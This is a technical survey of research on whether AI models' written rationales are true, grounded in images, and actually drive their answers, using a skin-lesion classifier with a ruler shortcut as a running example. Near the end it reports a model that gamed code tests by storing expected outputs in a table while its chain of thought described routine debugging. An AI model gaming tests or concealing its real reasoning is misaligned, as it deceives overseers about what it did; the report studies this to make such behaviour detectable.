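The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could digitally add rulers to 90% of the melanoma photographs and 10% of the others in a training set, obtain teacher rationales that never mention the rulers, and train one student on these rationales and another on labels alone. A third student would learn from photographs with rulers added at random. The researcher would then test all three on new lesions, showing each lesion once with a ruler and once without. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), which studies text models, provides a suitable criterion. It counts reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right only when the hint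 is present.

Comparing the accuracy gaps of the first two students would show whether the teacher's rationales reduce reliance on the ruler. Reading the first student's rationales for the answers that changed would show whether they ever mention the ruler. If the third student's rationales mentioned rulers just as often, the first student's mentions would only be descriptions of the image, not evidence that its rationales reveal the shortcut.

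## Checking each stated reason: is it true, is it in the image, does the answer depend on it

A cue test checks for one cause that the researcher chose in advance, but does not check the reasons given in the rationale. A researcher can also check whether each of those reasons is true, whether the image shows it, and whether the answer depends on it. The ruler classifier's sentence about the border is true and the image shows it, but the answer does not depend on it.

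### Is the stated reason true?

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation in text-only models can make a student's answers more accurate but its reasons less accurate. The researchers distilled the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two chains of thought for each of 10,178 questions. It first worked without the correct answer, but after five wrong attempts in a row it received the answer and wrote reasoning towards it. These answer-conditioned chains made up 4.3% of the training data.

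The researchers then split the student's chains into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step as correct, wrong or uncertain. The judge received the question, the correct answer and a single step, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence. The error rate leaves out the uncertain steps:

$$\text{step-error rate} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{correct}}}.$$

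Before distillation, the judge flagged 3,117 of the student's steps as wrong and 7,081 as correct, an error rate of 30.6%. After distillation, the student wrote fewer steps, and the judge flagged 4,113 as wrong and 4,058 as correct, an error rate of 50.3%. The teacher's error rate was 17.3%.

Over the same training, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, measured by sampling 64 answers to each question and taking the most common one. Distillation changed the most common answer from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the right answer had already been the second most common, so a modest shift in the sampled answers was enough for a large gain. With a single answer per question, which is what a doctor would normally get, accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 76.3%.

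In one example, both versions of the student chose the right answer, but the distilled version confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the rate of errors in the rationales rose from 22.1% before distillation to 37.5% after. Many developers building training data keep only rationales with correct answers, but this filter would miss most of these errors.

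The increase in wrong steps after distillation is well supported, but the exact error rates are not. Every model judge found an increase, as did two clinical experts who independently labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One expert's figures rose from 22.8% to 35.8% and the other's from 23.7% to 36.6%. The model judges disagreed about how many steps were wrong, however. GLM-4-32B put the undistilled student's error rate at 9.7%, less than a third of Kimi's figure, and gave no verdict on more than half of the steps.

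Part of the damage came from showing the teacher the answer. Jiang and colleagues retrained the student without the chains the teacher had written after seeing the answer, then audited it on 500 questions. The average increase in errors per question was 11.8 points, compared with 16.0 for the original student on the same questions. The removed chains were 4.3% of the data but accounted for about a quarter of the increase, although the confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.0 to 6.4 points. They also came from the questions the teacher found hardest, so difficulty may have caused some of the harm. Another student learned from a weaker teacher that had needed the answer for 11.0% of its chains, yet its error rate rose less, to 41.1%. The share of answer-conditioned chains evidently doesn't determine the damage by itself. That share was 100% in Rao's factory data, which is too far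 from 4.3% to extrapolate from this experiment.

The effect also depends on the student. The table gives results for five students on 500 questions each, with one chain per question.

| Student | Accuracy before → after | Step-error rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
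| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker than the other students, improved on both measures. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it lacked basic competence at the task and gained some from the teacher's text, whereas the stronger students mainly learned to sound like an expert. But the judge rated 14.9% of the distilled Mistral's steps as uncertain, and almost none of the original's. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, distillation would have left the error rate unchanged at about 57%.

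On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, distillation hardly changed the error rate. Explanations for these questions are short and closely tied to the answer. But in medicine, a student model can choose the right diagnosis and still get the physiology wrong, and checking the answer won't reveal the error. A rationale about a skin lesion probably falls between these two cases, since it makes few general claims but those claims require specialist knowledge. Similar errors could have gone unnoticed in LiteMedCoT-VL's training explanations, which no clinician reviewed.

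None of this measures faithfulness, since a step can be wrong whether or not it influenced the answer, as Jiang and colleagues state. Their one test of influence used confidence trajectories. Before writing anything, the original model gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the distilled model, which also settled on its answer slightly later. The distilled model may therefore have depended more on its reasoning, even though that reasoning contained more errors. But its lower starting probability could also reflect less practice at answering immediately, as with the students of DeepSeek-R1.

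A reader would have had little warning. The student used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often after distillation as before.

### Is the stated feature in the image?

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, check whether a VLM's rationale is grounded, one sentence at a time. A judging model first writes a description of the image. It then sorts the sentences of the rationale into perception steps, which report something visible, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. "The border is irregular" is a perception step, and "this suggests melanoma" is a reasoning step. Only perception steps can match or contradict the image, so the score is

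$$\text{unfaithful perception rate} = \frac{\text{perception steps that the image does not support}}{\text{all perception steps}}.$$

"Unfaithful" in this name means not grounded.

The researchers tested four 7-billion-parameter VLMs on multiple-choice perception benchmarks. All four were built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained to reason with reinforcement learning, one of them after supervised fine-tuning. None was a student model distilled for a classification task.

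| Model | Benchmark | Ungrounded perception steps | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% | 30.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 78.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% |

On MMVP, the most accurate model made the most ungrounded statements and the least accurate model made the fewest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but accuracy is a poor substitute for checking the statements. Each rationale contains several perception steps, so the share of rationales with an ungrounded statement can be higher than the rate per step. If a rationale has three perception steps and the mistakes are independent, a rate of 13.4% per step means that about 35% of rationales contain at least one ungrounded statement.

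To test the judges, two members of the research team annotated 300 rationales by hand. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with them on the number of perception steps in each rationale (correlation 0.93), but less closely on the number of ungrounded steps (0.69). Both figures compare counts per rationale, so a judge could agree with a person that there was one mistake while flagging a different sentence.

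Uppaal and colleagues also used a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to repair rationales. The judge looked for the first ungrounded sentence, and the VLM rewrote it up to three times before continuing. This cut ThinkLite-VL's rate of ungrounded sentences on MMVP from 8.4% to 1.7% and raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 39.7%. When ThinkLite-VL had to find its own mistakes, the rate fell only to 6.5%. Such a check could remove an invented blue-white veil, but it would keep the ruler classifier's sentence about the border because that sentence is grounded.

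#### Picture pairs with known differences

Even a good judge may misread an image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by asking a VLM to find differences between two images that the researchers already know. They made 3,000 pairs by recolouring, removing or moving one to five objects in photographs of everyday scenes, and people then checked each pair. The researchers can therefore compare the model's statements with a reliable list of differences.

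In the main test, a VLM first gives the number of differences. The next prompt repeats that number as a fact and instructs the model to describe the differences. A model that reported four differences where there are two must either correct the number or describe differences that don't exist. GPT-4o then checks each description against the list of real differences, and the score is the share of descriptions that match one.

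The table gives this score for three small general-purpose VLMs and for GLM-4.5V, a much larger model that scored highest. It also shows how well the models identified the kinds of objects that had changed.

| Model | Objects named that had changed | Changed objects that it named | Descriptions that match a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.1% | 31.0% | 29.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 29.3% | 27.2% |
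| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 37.4% | 20.1% | 23.4% |
| GLM-4.5V | 88.9% | 57.2% | 58.3% |

More than 70% of the small models' descriptions matched no real difference. That is far worse than the rates Uppaal and colleagues found, but comparing two crowded photographs is harder than describing one, and the prompt encourages invention. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a student would invent a feature of a single weld. They do suggest that a model may invent observations when the format requires more than it can make. If every rationale in the training data lists three features, the student will probably list three for every photograph, even when it can detect only one.

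Lv and colleagues also asked models, in separate questions, whether the two pictures were the same and whether they were different. A model contradicts itself if it answers "yes" to both. InternVL2.5-8B did so on 32.5% of easy pairs but only 12.5% of hard ones. It contradicted itself less on the hard pairs mostly because it missed the difference, calling the pictures the same 98.4% of the time.

Some of the benchmark's other figures are hard to use. One score counts only exact answers for the number of differences, and a related score adds partial credit for near misses. Partial credit can only raise a score, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 65.0% on exact counts and 42.8% with partial credit, so at least one of the published definitions must be wrong.

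### Does the answer depend on the stated feature?

The editing tests described earlier change the words of a rationale and leave the image alone. To find out whether the answer depends on the border itself, a researcher has to change the border. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automate this in four stages:

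1. The VLM answers a question about an image and then explains its answer.
2. A language model picks out the visual features that the explanation cites.
3. An image-editing model changes one cited feature and leaves the rest of the picture as it was.
4. The VLM answers and explains again, and a judging model compares the results.

The judge gives two marks for each feature $i$. The prediction mark $\text{PCS}_i$ is 1 if the new answer is consistent with the edit, and the explanation mark $\text{NCC}_i$ is 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit. Otherwise they are 0. The Counterfactual Consistency Score for an explanation that cites $k$ features is

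$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{PCS}_i \cdot \text{NCC}_i.$$

Suppose the skin student answers "melanoma" and cites an irregular border and uneven colour. When an editor smooths the border, the student answers "harmless" and mentions a smooth border, so this feature scores 1. When the editor evens the colour, the student mentions the even colour but still answers "melanoma". If the judge expected the answer to change, the colour scores 0, and the explanation scores 0.5 overall.

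Ding and colleagues chose 120 image-question pairs from OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions that require outside knowledge. Of the five general-purpose VLMs they tested, only Qwen2.5-VL-7B is known to be small.

| Model | Answer consistent with the edit | Explanation reflects the edit | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion parameters | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral, 12 billion | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
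| InternVL3, 14 billion | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

For roughly a third of the features that Qwen2.5-VL-7B cited, its answer did not respond to the edits as the judge expected. If the edits and the judge were sound, a reader would have been wrong to rely on the explanation in these cases. The models wrote these explanations after answering, but that alone does not make them unfaithful.

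The combined score mixes dependence with grounding. If smoothing the border changes the diagnosis but the new explanation doesn't mention the border, the combined score is 0, even though the edit showed that the diagnosis depended on the border. The first column of figures is a better measure of whether the answer depends on the feature.

#### Judges and edited pictures

The scores depend heavily on the model that extracts the features and judges the results. With the same image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was used for these steps and 0.555 when Qwen3-235B was used. That difference is about as large as the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the table. Changing the image editor moved the score by at most 0.03.

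The judge uses the instruction sent to the editor to decide whether the new answer is right. If the editor fails to smooth the border, a student that correctly keeps answering "melanoma" is marked wrong.

An edit can also change too much. The instructions for writing edits require a change to a single element, but one of the worked examples turns a male firefighter into a woman and replaces the fire hose with a cello. It also lists fire and smoke among the things to exclude. If the VLM no longer answers "firefighter", it's unclear which change was responsible. In a skin photograph, smoothing a border might blur the surrounding skin or alter its colour, and the student might react to that instead. Ding and colleagues suggest using masks to confine each edit and measuring how much the edited image differs from the original. Making an edit of the same size to a feature the rationale doesn't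 cite would also help. If that changes the answer just as often, the student is probably reacting to the editing.

#### Features that back each other up

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because the image may contain other evidence for it. Let $b$, $c$ and $d$ be 1 if a lesion has an irregular border, uneven colour and a large diameter, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a student follows a sensible rule and answers "melanoma" when at least two of these signs are present:

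$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases}\text{melanoma} & \text{if } b + c + d \ge 2,\\ \text{harmless} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the lesion has all three signs, removing any one of them leaves two, and the answer stays the same. A test that edits one feature at a time would show no effect for any of the three, although the student relies only on them. A researcher has to remove features in combination to discover the rule. Testing every combination takes seven edited pictures for three features and 31 for five, and each extra edit could introduce an artefact. Recording the student's probability for "melanoma" can reveal an effect too small to change the answer after a single edit, but not if the student follows a strict rule like this one.

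Now suppose a different student answers "melanoma" if it detects *either* an irregular border or a ruler. For a photograph with both, smoothing the border alone doesn't change the answer, and neither does painting out the ruler alone. The rationale cites only the border, so a test that edits what the rationale cites would never edit the ruler. Such a test can expose a stated reason that had no effect, but finding a cause that the rationale left out still requires somebody to suspect the ruler.

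### Better answers that respond less to evidence

The best experiment on whether distillation itself makes a student less responsive to evidence uses text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, gave models questions about scientific papers. For each question, they changed one crucial fact in the paper, along with any passages that depended on it, so that a different answer became correct. They call it "evidence bypass" when a model answers correctly for the original paper and gives the same answer for the edited one.

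The researchers compared several kinds of training on QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing. The student was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The third row of the table is chain-of-thought distillation.

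| Training | Accuracy on original papers | Accuracy on edited papers | Evidence bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Teacher's chains of thought with correct answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

Each step down the table brings better answers about the original papers and worse answers about the edited ones. Training on chains of thought increased bypass more than training on answers alone, so learning to write out reasons did not make this student follow the evidence more closely. The share of the student's relevant claims that the paper supported also fell, from 69.8% to 64.2% with chains of thought and to 57.0% with on-policy distillation. Because bypass counts only questions that a model first got right, each row covers a slightly different set of questions. Accuracy on the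 edited papers covers the same questions in every row, and it also declines.

Prior knowledge seems to be part of the cause. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the untrained student favoured the original answer when it was not given the paper. On-policy distillation raised bypass by 5 points on the questions where this preference was weakest and by 20 points on those where it was strongest.

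They also prove that ordinary training data can't rule out the problem. If each question comes with only one paper, a model that ignores the paper and answers from the question can fit the training data exactly as well as one that reads the paper. The proof doesn't apply directly to image classification, because a skin classifier gets the same question about every photograph and must use the photograph to succeed. But it can still ignore the lesion's border if a ruler in the photograph predicts the label equally well.

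Two changes to the training reduced bypass. When the researchers showed the teacher the exact passage that settles each question, bypass under on-policy distillation fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, and accuracy on the original papers rose to 60.6%. Unlike giving the teacher the answer, this tells it where to look. For images, an inspector's outline of the defect might do the same. Training on pairs of papers that support different answers to the same question helped less, lowering bypass to 25.9%, but the teacher needed no extra information. Training a student on photographs of the same lesion with and without an irregular border, each correctly labeled, would similarly encourage it to use the border. Nobody can collect such pairs from patients, so they would depend on edited images.

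### Can a reader tell which sentences mattered?

All these checks take work, and it would be convenient if an experienced reader could spot the important sentences by reading. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can do this with text-only solutions to mathematics problems. They first measured the importance of each step. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from the text $s$. The importance of a step $a$ that follows $s$ is

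$$A(s,a) = V(s \text{ with } a \text{ added}) - V(s),$$

which they estimated by having the model finish the solution 50 times from each point. In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. One of these sentences had no effect. The other, which questioned the position of a point, raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. On the page, the two look much alike.

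Steps that shifted the probability by more than 0.1 were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in the main test. The researchers asked models of up to 32 billion parameters to find these steps from the text, and also trained models to do it. Among the steps that the trained models ranked in their top half-percent, 55% to 60% really were important when the solution ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were when it ended in a right answer. Even a perfect reader would have scored only about 72% on the right-answer solutions, because the measurements are noisy.

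These readers were all models, and a human mathematician might do better. The solutions also ran to dozens of steps or more, whereas a small VLM's rationale may have three sentences. But a dermatologist reading such a rationale has less to go on than a mathematician, since its sentences rarely build on one another. A reader cannot tell from "the border is irregular" and "the colour is uneven" which observation moved the student towards "melanoma", or whether either did.

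This measure also has a redundancy problem, because a step can be logically necessary and still have zero importance if the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway. Du and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, since such a step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the answer. But zero importance doesn't prove that the model could have done without the step.

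They also applied the measure to a cue test, in which Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 stories about people's conduct, with and without a hint that favoured one verdict. Without the hint, 58% of its chains of thought contained at least one important step. With the hint, its verdict matched the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of the chains contained an important step. In most cases the verdict was already almost certain, and the sentences that followed, including any that mentioned the hint, made little difference.

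## Training and decoding methods meant to make rationales faithful

Several groups have tried to build faithfulness into a model instead of testing for it afterwards, but they define it differently. Some tie the answer to the rationale, some tie the rationale to the image or to a computer program, and some train the model directly on a measure of faithfulness. A developer who wants to fix the skin student has to choose carefully among these methods, because the student's main fault is that a ruler affects what it writes.

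### Training the student to follow its rationale

A rationale-first student can ignore its rationale without penalty, because every rationale in its training data supports the right label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this for text-only models in *SCOTT*, using the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter T5 as the student.

They began with the teacher's wording. The teacher received the correct answer with each question but still tended to write sentences that would fit any answer. To explain why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, it wrote that the back is a part of the body and "is not a fruit". Contrastive decoding penalises this kind of filler. At each step it picks the token $t$ with the highest value of

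$$\log P(t \mid q, a^*) + \log \frac{P(t \mid q, a^*)}{P(t \mid q, a')},$$

where $q$ is the question with the text so far, $a^*$ is the correct answer, and $a'$ is a wrong answer or a blank.

Suppose a teacher is explaining the label "melanoma". The word "brown" has a probability of 0.30 whichever label the teacher receives, while "irregular" has 0.20 given "melanoma" and 0.05 given "harmless". Ordinary decoding picks "brown". Contrastive decoding scores "brown" at $0.30^2/0.30 = 0.30$ and "irregular" at $0.20^2/0.05 = 0.80$, so it picks "irregular".

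Annotators found that 63% of the contrastive rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones, though they often disagreed with one another. Supporting the answer is also an easy standard to meet. One contrastive rationale that the annotators preferred cites a daily sodium limit of 2,400 mg, and about 0.5 g of sodium in a dozen pickles, as the reason the pickles would not ease hypertension. But 0.5 g is roughly a fifth of the limit, which if anything supports the opposite answer. With images, the method could also make a teacher more likely to write "irregular" about a smooth border, because it favours words that distinguish the labels without checking them against the picture.

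Wang and colleagues then changed the student's training. They told the teacher that a wrong answer $a'$ was correct, collected its justification $r'$, and trained the student to give $a'$ after reading $r'$. The additional loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\log P(a' \mid q, r').$$

The loss on counterfactual examples covers only the answer, so the student does not practise writing false rationales. It helps by penalising students that take part of their answer from the input instead of the rationale. If a student takes a share $\lambda$ of its answer from the rationale and the rest from the input, its loss on ordinary examples is zero for every $\lambda$. On a counterfactual example, the input points to $a^*$ and the rationale to $a'$, so the student gives $a'$ a probability of $\lambda$. The loss is then $-\log\lambda$, which is 0.69 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and reaches zero only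 at $\lambda = 1$.

To avoid confusing the student, the researchers put the word "Counterfactual" at the start of these examples and "Factual" at the start of the others. But a student could then fit both kinds perfectly by following the rationale only when it sees "Counterfactual".

The results suggest that the students did not fully exploit this. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness with a simulator, a second model that predicts the student's answer with and without the rationale:

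$$\text{score} = \text{Acc}(q, r \to \text{student's answer}) - \text{Acc}(q \to \text{student's answer}).$$

Both changes raised this score across four question-answering datasets. However, the formula gives full credit to a rationale that simply states the answer, and many of the teacher's rationales end by doing so. A second test, which randomly replaced half the tokens in each student's rationale and measured the loss of accuracy, is more convincing. A student trained on human explanations lost as little as 1.1 points on one dataset, so it hardly used its rationale there. Students with counterfactual training lost more.

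All the distilled students were about equally accurate. The one trained on human explanations did slightly better, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the student bypassing the rationale. Larger students were more accurate but had lower faithfulness scores, presumably because they could answer more questions without the rationale.

For the skin student, a counterfactual example would pair a melanoma photograph with a rationale about a smooth border and the label "harmless". Training on enough of these would teach the student to base its answer on its rationale. But the ruler could still lead it to write "irregular border", and it would then be less able to use the image of the lesion to override that sentence.

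### Multiplying two predictions

A decoding method can also make a model use its rationale, without retraining. In *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025) changed only how a trained VLM chooses the words of its answer. They first tested whether general-purpose VLMs use their rationales by swapping each one for a rationale about a different image and question. The table gives accuracy in percent on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs.

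| What the model received with the question | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 40.00 | 45.34 |
| Image and its own rationale | 41.08 | 41.76 |
| Image and a rationale about another image | 41.88 | 41.75 |
| Its own rationale, no image | 40.15 | 37.87 |
| A rationale about another image, no image | 7.40 | 16.21 |

When the image was available, changing the rationale made almost no difference to the models' performance. Without the image, the wrong rationale severely hurt performance, so the models could read the text but didn't need it when they had the image.

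Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that VLMs often ignore their rationales. That is a fair reading of the accuracy results, but a sensible model should disregard a rationale about a different image. The test does not show what a model would do with a rationale that contradicts the image on the point in question. MedGemma's mediation score of 61.6% suggests that it might often follow such a rationale.

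Their remedy is to compute two separate predictions, one from the image and one from the rationale, and multiply them. With $x$ for the image, $r$ for the rationale, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the next token of the answer,

$$\hat{p}(y) \propto p(y \mid x, q)\; p(y \mid r, q)^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rationale. The rule exactly solves a trade-off between making the answer probable given the rationale and keeping it close to what the model would predict from the image.

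Suppose the skin student is given an image of a harmless mole beside a ruler. It assigns "melanoma" a probability of 0.8 from the image, because of the ruler. Its rationale describes a smooth border and even colour, and it assigns "melanoma" a probability of 0.1 from that text alone. With $\lambda = 1$, the products are $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ for "melanoma" and $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ for "harmless". Dividing by their sum gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.31, so the rationale corrects the label. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the probability is 0.67 and the label is still wrong.

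Suppose the ruler also led the student to write that the border is irregular, and that this text gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.9. The products are 0.72 and 0.02, and the probability of melanoma rises to 0.97. The ruler has affected the result twice, through the image and through the rationale. Multiplying the predictions corrects a shortcut only if the shortcut has not already affected the text.

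Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the rule by varying the quality of the rationales, which here were structured lists of the objects in the scene. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.88% with no rationale. With ordinary decoding, it scored 46.69% with its own rationales and, oddly, 51.76% with random ones. With the new rule, it scored 61.92% with its own, 63.11% with rationales written by GPT-4, and 41.74% with random ones. The new rule makes the answers depend on what the rationale contains, but this is almost guaranteed because its formula multiplies by the prediction made from the rationale.

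On most benchmarks, accuracy did not drop, but a query took about two-thirds longer than answering directly. The rule requires no retraining, so a developer could try it on an existing distilled student. If the student's rationales end by naming the label, though, the text-based prediction will mostly copy it.

### Rationales from programs and concept lists

*Fact* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the training rationales instead. GPT-3.5 writes a Python program that calls vision models to answer a question about an image. The researchers keep the programs that output the correct answer and turn the record of each run into prose. The record is faithful to the program in a strong sense, because the steps it lists produced the output.

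Some of this is lost in editing. Gao and colleagues remove branches of the code that did not run, merge repetitive output from loops, and have a language model fill in gaps in the logic. They also leave out conditions that turned out false, because they argue that a rationale should explain why something is so and not why it isn't. But if a program returns "melanoma" when the border is irregular and "harmless" otherwise, the failed condition is the whole reason it labels a lesion with a smooth border "harmless".

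The larger problem is in the student's training, which uses the separate label and rationale losses of *Distilling Step-by-Step!* with equal weight. The program's answer followed from its steps, but the student can imitate those steps in its rationale without its label depending on them.

The work does establish a gain in accuracy. After training on a specific task, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 35.5% on GQA with rationales and 32.6% without, and 77.6% against 70.1% on simple counting questions. The ablation for "faithfulness" is weaker than it looks, because its starting point is supposed to be a student trained on unfiltered program records, but all eight scores in that row are identical to those of the original untrained model. Compared with a student trained on labels alone, the one trained on filtered but unedited records did better on counting and slightly worse on GQA (30.8%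 against 30.9%). Gao and colleagues did not test whether changing a rationale changes an answer.

*WISE* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) produces rationales for image classification without a large teacher, and two of its test sets contain skin diseases. CLIP, a much smaller model that measures how well a phrase matches an image, scores each picture against a list of concepts such as feather colours or types of lesion. Decision trees then look for a short list of concepts that separates the image's correct class from the others, first among concepts that are present and then, if necessary, among those that are absent. A template turns the list into sentences. These rationales are also answer-conditioned, because the trees start from the correct label.

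The student, Qwen2-VL-7B, first learned to answer questions about single concepts and then to write whole rationales. Its "interpretability" score is the share of concepts in a rationale that agree with experts' annotations, a measure of grounding in this report's terms. Averaged over eight datasets, the score was 50.75% for the untrained model and 87.83% for the student. The student's accuracy was 82.69%, compared with 82.00% for a student trained on labels alone.

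That is a big improvement in grounding with no loss of accuracy, but the average doesn't show how often the student was wrong about the concepts it called present. On the skin dataset with three classes, the student mentioned 17 of the 22 possible concepts per image. It was right about 89% of the concepts it called absent but only 66% of those it called present. Most concepts are absent from most lesions, so calling one absent is easier. A dermatologist would care more about the errors in the positive findings.

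There is also reason to doubt that the listed concepts determine the student's label. A decision tree that used CLIP's concept scores to classify images was right only 41.92% of the time, about half as often as the student. Better concept detection might narrow the gap. But a student trained without concepts scored within a point of the one trained with them, so Qwen2-VL-7B can evidently classify these images some other way. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues did not test whether it does so when it also writes a rationale.

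How well the training rationales are grounded also limits what ordinary distillation can achieve. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, the training rationales agreed with their labels almost perfectly, but only 79.9% to 85.6% of them were grounded. For the rationales the small VLMs generated, the figure was between 60% and 80%.

### Rewarding the right part of the picture

Reinforcement learning makes it possible to reward a model for its steps as well as for its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, used this to train ViRL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that zooms in on parts of an image while it reasons. They want each zoom to contribute to the answer. What they actually reward is overlap with a reference region that contains the evidence:

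$$u = \frac{\text{area shared by the zoomed region and the reference region}}{\text{total area the two regions cover}}.$$

The method rewards a zoom if $u$ exceeds a threshold, adds a bonus for closer matches, and penalizes the zoom if $u$ falls short. It also gives zooms that hit the target more of the credit when the answer is right and less of the blame when it is wrong.

| Training | Correct answers on V\* Bench | Zooms on the right region |
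|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| Reward for answers only | 87.6% | The model stopped zooming |
| Zoom reward, equal credit for every step | 88.9% | 78.2% |
| Full method | 90.4% | 87.3% |

In the second row, the model was rewarded only for right answers, and it dropped its visible steps but still gained 16 points. The full method restored the steps and added another 2.8 points, so most of the improvement did not require zooming. The high figure in the last column shows that ViRL zooms in on the right place, but it does not show that the answer depends on what is there. Liu and colleagues tested this dependence in similar models by swapping the crops, and accuracy hardly changed, but the ViRL experiments do not include that test.

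Rewarding only answers can also lead a model to write reasoning that contradicts its answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes a model that derives −11 in its reasoning and then answers 10. *CORA* (2026) adds a reward from a small model that checks whether reasoning and answer agree, and *Faithful GRPO* (2026) imposes agreement and grounding as constraints during training. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) fine-tunes the model on filtered, grounded examples before reinforcement learning begins. These methods should reduce contradictions and invented features, as the repair procedure of Uppaal and colleagues does without training, but they would not correct the ruler classifier's sentence about the border.

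### Training on a measure of faithfulness

Jia and colleagues turned their three conditions into numbers and then into training methods. They tested these only on text tasks, though two of their models, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, are VLMs. Their main measure uses gradients. For each token $t$, they compute $g_t$, which is how strongly the loss on the answer responds to a small change in that token's representation. Let $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ be the totals of these values over the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. The prompt's share of the influence is

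$$\frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A},$$

and the chain's share is $G_C$ divided by the same sum. If the three totals are 3, 6 and 1, the shares are 0.3 and 0.6.

They tested the measure on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. The gradient shares ranked the two models in the expected order, but another of their measures reversed it. With only two models, any measure has a 50% chance of getting the order right by luck.

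One group of training methods changes how reinforcement learning updates the weights without changing the rewards. The most successful, called CoT Gradient, computes everything as usual but lets only the chain-of-thought positions contribute to the update. Another stops the answer from attending to the prompt during the update, which removes the direct path from prompt to answer while the model learns.

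In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model had to repair faulty code and earned its reward by passing visible tests. Under every training method, it learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table, so it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its chain of thought almost never revealed the table and described routine debugging instead. After training with CoT Gradient, the model cheated just as much, but its chain of thought usually contained the table, so a reader could detect the cheating.

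A mathematics experiment is a better test of generalisation, because the 7-billion-parameter model saw no hints in training. When the researchers added wrong hints afterwards, models followed them about equally often whether they had been trained ordinarily or with CoT Gradient. Explicit mentions of hints in the chains became rarer as ordinary training went on, but held steady with CoT Gradient. By a looser measure, the hint was evident in about 90% of the CoT Gradient chains that followed one. Accuracy without hints was unaffected.

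The looser measure is somewhat suspect. In a related arithmetic experiment, a chain counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number. But a chain that arrives at the hinted answer will contain that number even if it presents it as the result of a calculation. Forcing the answer to pass through the chain would therefore raise such a count without making the model more open about where the number came from.

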